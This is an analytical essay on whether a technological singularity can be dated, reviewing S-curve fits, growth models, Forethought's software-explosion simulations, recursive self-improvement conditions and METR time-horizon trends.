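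Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that this is a general problem with sigmoids (S-shaped curves). Early data give a good estimate of k but hardly any information about the ceiling, and the reverse is true after the midpoint. The problem is worse if the curve might not be logistic. In one of their examples, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so even perfect measurements before that point would give no information about the ceiling.

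Fitted curves also tend to predict a slowdown too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the epidemic reached its real midpoint, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of each forecast. They cite a similar error with COVID-19, in a July 2020 paper that predicted a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many.

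### Modis's argument that every exponential bends

Modis, a physicist who has fitted S-curves to many trends, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth that remains. On this view, every natural exponential is the early part of an S-curve.

This gives a reason to expect a ceiling but doesn't determine its height, for which Modis proposes a rule of thumb. In three cases (US oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population), he judges that the trend began to have a serious impact on society when it was at 7–13% of its final level. A trend that has just begun to matter should therefore have at most about a 14-fold increase left. It will begin to slow after roughly three or four more doubling times, according to the midpoint formula.

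The rule would supply the missing number if it were reliable. But the transistor count had not reached a ceiling, so Modis made its curve level off by the late 2020s. When a trend begins to have a serious impact is also a matter of opinion.

Kurzweil, whom Modis was arguing against, agrees that exponentials eventually turn into S-curves, but thinks this will happen too long after the singularity to matter in practice. They therefore disagree mostly about how high the ceiling is, which cannot be determined from early data.

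### How the predicted slowdowns fared

One of Modis's forecasts did well for several years. He fitted an S-curve to the share of US deaths caused by AIDS, using data up to 1988, when many people feared that the share would keep rising. The curve approached a ceiling of 2.3% in the late 1990s. The actual share followed it until about 1995, then fell as effective drugs became available.

Modis's forecast for Internet use failed. In 2005, he thought that US use had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, put it at about 92% and still rising. This should have been an easy case, because a percentage has a known maximum of 100, but the fit gave a ceiling that was too low. Fisher and Severini add that Modis did not present the forecast as strictly scientific.

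Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise by less than a factor of eight after 2012. His latest example, Intel's Poulson processor, had about 3 billion, so the ceiling would be below 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023.

Modis also concluded that US economic output had almost reached the midpoint of its logistic curve, a type of S-curve, and would grow more slowly from 2013 onwards. The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its midpoint level, so this implied that output could only about double again. Instead, inflation-adjusted output rose by more between 2013 and 2023 than in the previous ten years, although the earlier period included a deep recession. The S-curve did not forecast well even though, by his measure of error, it had fitted past output about three times better than an exponential.

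### The next milestone

Modis's forecast for history as a whole uses the same milestones that other researchers used to predict a singularity. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity that a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is therefore

ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the same for every milestone and ΔT is the gap in years. In his tables I is 1, so "complexity" is just the number of milestones per year. A value of 0.035 means a gap of about 29 years.

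He then plots complexity against milestone number and fits two curves. If complexity grows exponentially with each milestone, the gaps between milestones shrink and their dates converge on a singularity. If complexity follows a bell-shaped curve, as it would if total complexity followed an S-curve, the gaps eventually get longer.

| Milestone after the Internet | Date from the exponential | Date from the S-curve |
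|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024; first published in 2022) reports that none of the five milestones had appeared, so Modis kept the date of 2033. But *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as the next milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years before that date. Modis now expects the following milestone in 2050–2052 and says that complexity is at its peak.

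The missing milestones are good evidence against the exponential, but they don't show that a slowdown has begun. From the Renaissance to AI, the gaps between his milestones are 316, 123, 50, 45 and 28 years. Each is shorter than the one before, so by his own definition the rate of change was still rising, and the decline appears only in the part of the curve he extrapolated.

Fisher and Severini raise a more basic objection to applying S-curves to history. Logistic growth is a natural assumption for something with a built-in maximum, such as a share of the population. But nobody knows whether technological history as a whole has a maximum, and fitting an S-curve assumes that it does.

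### Knowing that a curve must bend

Scott Alexander, who had earlier written that the singularity was cancelled, criticizes forecasts of this kind in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He accepts that no real process can grow exponentially forever, but he objects to using this fact to suggest that AI progress will stop soon, because a curve can stay exponential for a long time before it bends.

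He gives three examples of forecasters who predicted a bend too early. Official forecasters repeatedly expected new solar installations to level off, but installations kept growing. The UN repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten out in countries where they continued to fall. The third example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which used METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate.

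Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, just before the end of the data, as we would expect from Sandberg and colleagues' work. On such a curve, AI could at most double the task length it had reached by that June. Alexander shows that the next model was well above the curve.

He is a little unfair to present this as a failed prediction. Ge and colleagues say that they are only showing that METR's data could fit a slowdown as well as an exponential, not offering a rigorous forecast, and they accept that the data alone cannot rule out either. But the result does show that a midpoint from such a fit is a poor guide to the date.

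They also offer a more interesting model, in which AI capability is the product of several technologies that each follow an S-curve. Growth can stay fast as long as new technologies take off while older ones level off. With five technologies whose midpoints come three years apart, growth slows in steps and ends about 15 years after the first one takes off. With eight, it ends after 24 years. Forecasting the end date therefore requires knowing how many breakthroughs are still to come, which past growth does not determine.

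Alexander thinks the best way to date a bend is to understand what causes the growth. For an epidemic, that means knowing how quickly the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. If we know nothing about the process, he recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

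t / (T + t)

He dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, so T is seven years. This gives a 50% chance that the trend lasts at least another seven years and a 22% chance that it ends within two.

Lindy's law gives a calendar date without a growth model, because it uses the age of the trend as its time scale. But that date depends on when the trend began. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, which would give nine more years instead of seven. The law also assumes we are seeing the trend at a random point in its life. Even if the law is right, it predicts only when the trend will change, and the change could be an acceleration.

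### Stagnation without a ceiling

Growth can also fade when there is no limit on what people can discover. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. The model explains technological progress by the amount of research, but takes population growth, which eventually limits the number of researchers, as given from outside. In the notation of the background section, the equation is

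growth rate of A = θ S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and θ is the rate constant. As before, λ is the response to extra researchers and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

When β is above 0, technology grows at a constant rate only if the number of researchers, S, keeps rising. If S grows at a rate of n per year, technology growth settles at λn/β. With λ = 1, β = 2 and 4% more researchers every year, technology improves by 2% a year.

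If the number of researchers stops growing when technology is improving at a rate of g₀, the growth rate t years later is

g = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

The growth rate falls towards zero but never reaches it, and A keeps rising for ever. There is no midpoint, so a forecaster has to choose what counts as stagnation. One option is a halving of the growth rate, which takes a time of 1/(βg₀).

This is easier to estimate than a ceiling, because researchers can measure how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. Fisher and Severini cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, which defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort. Bloom and his colleagues estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to take more than 18 times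 as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The transistor example shows why someone who looks only at the growth curve can miss the problem. The number of transistors kept doubling at a fairly steady pace because companies kept hiring more researchers, so a fit to the counts alone would have shown an ordinary exponential.

Research productivity that halves every 13 years falls by 5.3% a year. If λ is 1, this equals βg₀, so the formula gives the future growth rate if the number of researchers stopped rising today:

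| Growth compared with today | Years until it happens |
|---|---|
| One half | 19 |
| One quarter | 56 |
| One tenth | 169 |

Growth takes 19 years to halve instead of 13 because slower progress also uses up the easy ideas more slowly. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so that λ is ½, all three times double.

These are intervals, not calendar dates. They start when research effort stops growing, which could be far in the future even though population growth has slowed. Suppose the population is constant and one worker in a hundred does research. Employers could double the number of researchers every 13 years for 86 years before every worker was a researcher. They would run short of suitable people much earlier, but the 86-year limit is known in advance.

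### Davidson's two futures

Tom Davidson used this theory in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He thought it about 75% likely that semi-endogenous models explain the steady growth of the last century or so. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, while the number of researchers has grown exponentially. The UN expects population growth to slow considerably this century. If growth in the number of researchers slows with it, the models imply that output per person will grow more slowly too, and Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible.

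He also considers it plausible that world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. This would happen if AI systems can replace human researchers and other workers, because smaller families had broken the feedback loop between output and ideas, and AI would restart it.

Davidson, who calls both stagnation and an explosion plausible, has a reason to doubt that growth will stay at 2% indefinitely. Most models that explain technological progress produce steady exponential growth only if one of their parameters has exactly the right value. With a slightly different value, growth either speeds up without limit or fades to zero. In the semi-endogenous model, steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing at a constant rate, which Davidson does not expect to last until 2100.

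Economists in the most recent survey Davidson found expected steady growth anyway. On average, they forecast that output per person would grow by 2.1% a year for the rest of the century. Davidson notes that they saw growth figures only for the 20th century and were not asked about explosive growth. He mentions one model in which market forces keep growth steady without such a coincidence. It slightly raised his confidence in steady growth, but he found some of its implications implausible.

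Davidson's report does not date either future. Which comes first depends on how quickly AI takes over research compared with how quickly growth in the human research workforce slows. Both can be measured in years, but the theory does not determine them.

### Bottlenecks and innovations

Fisher and Severini also compare three possible futures, without any time scale. They call the growth of bottlenecks B and the growth of innovations I. A bottleneck is an obstacle that holds back progress elsewhere, such as a sector that improves too slowly for the sectors that depend on it.

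- If B is greater than I, the result is stagnation.
- If B equals I, progress is steady.
- If B is less than I, the result is a singularity, by which they mean innovations that keep making further innovations easier.

Fisher and Severini assume that both bottlenecks and innovations increase with the level of technology, and that both need more advanced technology as time goes on. Innovations add to technology in proportion to its present level, while bottlenecks do not change it. They use the three futures to sort people's expectations and do not claim to predict which will happen.

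To turn the comparison into a prediction, someone would have to count bottlenecks and innovations in the same unit. One innovation might clear ten bottlenecks, or only a tenth of one. The model also needs a rule for how uncleared bottlenecks slow down research. Without that rule, technology can keep improving even if B stays greater than I forever, because bottlenecks do not subtract from it.

Suppose that each innovation clears one bottleneck, and that 12 bottlenecks and 10 innovations appear every year. The backlog grows by two a year. If it starts at zero and progress stops when it reaches 100, stagnation comes after 50 years. If the same numbers appear every decade instead, stagnation comes after 500 years. B is greater than I in both cases, so comparing them shows that stagnation will come, but not when. To calculate the date, a forecaster would need both rates per year, the size of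 the present backlog and the level at which it stops progress.

Even the direction could change, because the comparison between B and I is for a single moment. B might be greater than I today but less than I once AI systems do research, so a forecaster would also have to measure how each rate changes as technology advances.

Bloom and colleagues' figures allow a similar comparison between quantities that researchers can measure, with falling research productivity in place of bottlenecks and growing research effort in place of innovations. If productivity halves every 13 years, growth speeds up when research effort doubles in less than 13 years and slows down when doubling takes longer.

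## Can measurements of AI progress supply the time scale?

Bloom and his colleagues could say how quickly growth would fade because they had measured, in years, how fast ideas get harder to find. Researchers have made similar measurements of AI, such as the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, the number of people doing AI research and the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. Many of the quantities they track double in months. Each estimate gives a growth rate per month or per year, which Kokotajlo's 2020 simulation lacked.

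### Returns to software research

The research organisation Forethought used such measurements in the two 2025 reports on software intelligence explosions discussed in the section on delays. In the first, Eth and Davidson begin with a toy model in which AI systems on a fixed stock of computers write research papers. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two systems. If the next doubling needs three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half. If this pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the total time is 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months. But if the second doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, the third takes four and a half, and progress keeps slowing.

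The 8-month result depends on the invented rate of one paper a month. At one paper a year, the same model would reach infinity after 8 years.

The returns to software research determine which of the two outcomes occurs. They are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If this number is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Researchers can estimate it before anyone automates research by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are per year, so their ratio has no unit of time and doesn't give a date.

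The research group Epoch AI estimated returns of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which is compatible with both outcomes.

In the second report, Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 and adjust it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimated returns afterwards |
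|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's figure for image recognition) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger computers on which to discover new methods | 1.7 |
| Software will be closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment draws on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and the fourth compares two measured doubling times, but other steps are mostly judgement. Without the first adjustment, the chain would end below 1 and the median forecast would be a fizzle. Davidson and Houlden allow for returns between 0.4 and 3.6.

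Even at 1.2, the feedback is weak, because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work and need computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. Together, the two medians give a growth exponent r of 1.05, so each doubling of software at first takes about 3% less time than the one before. At this value, an error of 0.05 in r either halves the time remaining or removes the singularity (see the earlier table of errors).

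### The initial speed-up and the distance to the limits

Automation would also speed up research immediately, before any feedback. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but the speed-up is much smaller because the stock of computers stays the same.

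In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 2.8, for a combined speed-up of about 15. Estimates from a survey of five AI researchers imply a speed-up of 10 when the researchers judged the total directly and 28 when they judged its sources separately. Davidson and Houlden choose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They say this is cautious, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

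The speed-up is a ratio, so the model still needs a measured doubling time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to include improvements made after training, then to three because a more capable system is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. With a speed-up of 8, software would double every 11 days just after automation. If the true starting figure were six months, software would double every 23 days, and everything later in the simulation would also take twice as long.

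The last parameter is how far training efficiency can rise before it reaches a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden equate a human lifetime of learning with about 10²⁴ computing operations, and assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. They allow for a factor of between 10² and 10⁶, and a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because human learning is far from perfect. For instance, people see little data relative to the size of their brains and spend much of their time on things other than work.

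The total is a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶. The effective computing power used to develop AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. Davidson and Houlden say the estimate is massively uncertain and involves a fair amount of guesswork.

The returns fall by the same amount with each doubling of software and reach zero at the ceiling. If they start at 1.2, they drop below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on.

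### How much of the result comes from feedback?

Davidson and Houlden's headline figures from the section on delays come from many simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The next table compares the simulation results with a much simpler calculation, in which software progress jumps to its new speed and stays there. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of AI progress count as six years of software progress.

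| Outcome | Forethought's simulations | Initial speed-up with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback makes almost no difference to the one-year forecasts, presumably because it speeds up progress in some runs and slows it in others. They therefore depend mainly on the range chosen for the initial speed-up. The feedback affects the chance of a very fast burst much more.

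### The clock starts at automation

As in Solomonoff's model, all these intervals begin at a milestone, in this case the day an AI company deploys a system that fully automates its research. If the toy model's singularity comes 8 months after that day, it could arrive in 2029 or 2049, depending on when the company deploys the system.

The starting date has to come from a separate forecast. METR's simple timelines model could provide one, with its median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation. Adding 8 months gives 2033, but the two models don't match exactly, because 99% automation need not mean 30 copies of every researcher at 30 times human speed. An error of several years in the starting date would also outweigh any precision in the 8 months.

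Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI's contribution rises gradually over five years before full automation. The conclusion about three and ten years of progress stayed the same. This version avoids a sudden start, but someone still has to decide how far along that five-year rise today's AI is.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

A more direct approach is to measure the loop as it is now. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and full automation alone does not guarantee it.

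Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Suppose that better algorithms make training three times as efficient. Past data suggest that this raises the index by about 7 points, roughly as much as tripling computing power would. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, effort roughly triples. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling effort therefore triples efficiency again, and the loop just sustains itself.

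They estimate that each point actually adds about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. AI models had gained about 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. At 9% a point, tripling efficiency would multiply research effort by only 1.9, so the loop is too weak.

This conclusion is sensitive to the input data. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. If research effort still triples each year and everything else stays the same, those estimates change the threshold as follows.

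| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

9% would be enough under the highest estimate, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2–4% per index point. The loop would then have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to reach the 15% threshold, which is close to Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times.

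The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had occurred over the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17%, above their main threshold.

Even a perfect measurement would not give a date, because each of the three numbers is a ratio. On the 9% estimate, the product is now 0.56. If it rose by 0.1 a year, it would reach 1 in a little over four years, and if it rose by 0.2, in about two. Cunningham and colleagues say that tracking this product and extrapolating when it might cross 1 is arguably the most important measurement for judging whether the acceleration will occur. Companies currently publish too little to do this well, with almost no data, for example, on how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

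Crossing 1 might also produce only a short burst, for the reason behind Amdahl's law. If training involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. A similar problem arises if better algorithms need more powerful computers to show their benefits. AI systems could then invent methods that don't help on a fixed stock of hardware.

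Cunningham and colleagues also cite forecasts made without a settled model. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, and it could come true even if no self-sustaining acceleration follows.

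### METR's time horizon as a clock

A forecaster can extend a measured trend instead of modelling the causes of progress. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, to which Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

The horizon is measured in hours of human work and the doubling time in calendar days, so only the doubling time can be used to forecast a date.

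*Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from METR, lists time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's tracker listed a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. An increase from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings. The table shows how long seven doublings take at the doubling times fitted to different periods, counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

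| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time to a 2,000-hour horizon | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 200 days | 3.8 years | start of 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years | autumn 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years | end of 2027 |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 2.3 years | mid-2028 |

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) later gave 4.2 months for a stricter horizon at which systems succeed 80% of the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave roughly four months.

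The choice of period moves the date by about two years. An error in the current horizon matters less. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If horizons double every four months, that shifts the date by about six weeks.

A larger problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June figures as not robust. The trend may have continued, sped up or slowed since then, and METR's measurements can't show which until it has longer tasks.

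A 2,000-hour horizon also doesn't correspond to a known event, so a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which AI could automate research. If the right horizon is ten times longer, the forecast date moves 13 months later, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, in which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that going from one-month projects to two-month projects may require fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. Another is that AI could speed up its own development.

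If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, all the doublings together take 4/0.1 = 40 months, calculated as for the shrinking rounds in the section on delays. The table assumes a present horizon of 16 hours.

| Each doubling is shorter by | 7 doublings (2,000 hours) | 20 doublings (17 million hours) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 months | 80 months | never |
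| 5% | 24 months | 51 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 21 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 18 months | 26 months | 27 months |

The shrinkage changes the forecast for a 2,000-hour target by less than a year, but it changes the forecast for an infinite horizon from 27 months to never. Forecasts for moderately longer tasks are therefore much more reliable than forecasts for AI that can handle tasks of any length.

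Critics can fairly object that the infinity follows from the assumption. Any fixed percentage above zero produces a finite date, however weak the evidence for that percentage. The date also does not depend on the present horizon. If today's systems had a horizon of 16 seconds instead of 16 hours, the third row would still give an infinite horizon after 40 months. A model whose final date does not depend on how capable AI is today needs strong independent support for its rate of shrinkage.

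Measurements of AI progress do not yet supply the time scale. METR's fits gave shorter doubling times for more recent periods, which favours acceleration. But later estimates of about four months are longer than the 89-day doubling time fitted to the period since 2024, and they should be shorter if doubling times were steadily shrinking. The comparison isn't decisive, because the estimates use different data and one uses a different success rate. Still, they fit a single change of pace at least as well as a continuing acceleration.

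*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague for the AI Futures Project, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months at the lower value and 45 at the higher. If each takes only 5% less, that date moves back by more than three years.

According to Davidson and Houlden, the median forecast in *AI 2027*'s second estimate was 8 months from an AI that outperforms the best human coders to one that is far better than any human AI researcher. They very roughly equate this advance with six years of progress at recent rates, and give about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the scenario's median. As in their own model, the 8 months start when AI reaches a milestone, so this estimate would not correct a three-year error in the milestone's forecast date.

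### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Ord cautions that a time horizon could become infinite without AI becoming as intelligent as a human. An infinite horizon would mean that a system could do the kinds of tasks in METR's tests with perfect reliability, whatever their length. The system might still be unable to learn continually, learn from a few examples or think creatively. Other systems might also be far more capable, even at the tested skills.

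The infinity can arise from steady progress, as it did for the machine's time between failures in the background section. Suppose a system makes fatal errors at a constant rate while it works. A 50% horizon of 16 hours means an error rate of about 4.3% per hour of task length. If developers reduce that rate by one percentage point each year, the horizon is 30 hours after two years, 210 hours after four, and infinite after four years and four months. The horizon follows a hyperbola because the error rate falls to zero in a straight line.

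Ord adds that growth in measures like this seems unlikely to shorten the time it takes to build the next AI system, because the duration of a task becomes infinite but the speed of work does not. So even a confirmed date for an infinite horizon would not be the date of a mathematical singularity in intelligence.

### A Tuesday in 2034

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, took the search for a date to a deliberately absurd extreme. He fitted a separate hyperbola to each of five measures:

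- scores on a general-knowledge test for AI
- the amount of AI output that a dollar buys
- the time between major releases
- the share of code written by the assistant Copilot
- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly

For each measure, he tried many singularity dates and looked for one that fitted better than earlier or later dates. Four measures had no such date, because the fit kept improving as he tried later dates and the hyperbola flattened into a straight line. Only the number of papers gave a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034, which he computed to the millisecond and marked with a countdown.

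Pedersen himself points out that the date measures how quickly researchers are becoming excited about AI. When a reader found errors in three of the test scores, Pedersen corrected them and the date did not change, because the scores had no influence on it. The Copilot series had two data points, so a hyperbola with two adjustable parameters fitted it perfectly.

His finding that the other measures grow linearly should not reassure anyone either. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, and he put output per dollar on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line.

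### Nordhaus's economic tests

If AI were about to transform the economy, economic statistics might show early signs. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in a study published as a working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021. Kendiukhov reports that the tests in the 2015 version tended to show that the singularity is not near. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the later version, in which Nordhaus concluded that economic growth would take 100 years or more to reach 20% a year.

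The key question for Nordhaus is how easily information, such as computing and software, can replace conventional inputs such as ordinary labour and machinery. If it replaces them easily, the economy relies more and more on whichever improves faster, but if production needs both, the one that improves more slowly limits growth.

To see how this leads to a date, suppose information inputs grow by 21% a year, conventional inputs grow by 1%, and information accounts for 5% of the value of all inputs. The economy then grows by about 2% a year. How quickly information's share rises from 5% depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between the two inputs.

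| Elasticity of substitution | What happens to the share of information | Years until growth reaches 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | It falls | never |
| 1.25 | It rises slowly | 74 |
| 2 | It rises quickly | 29 |

The example gives a result in years because the growth rates of both inputs are measured per year. A long forecast of this kind can change abruptly. If AI made information a much better substitute for human labour, the economy would move from one row to another, and past data would be a poor guide to the date.

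So far, newer evidence on output gives little reason to abandon Nordhaus's conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, which is far from explosive growth.

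This evidence is much stronger for the present economy than for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI could then improve very quickly at designing better algorithms while most firms noticed little change, so economic tests like Nordhaus's might detect the acceleration only after it was well under way.
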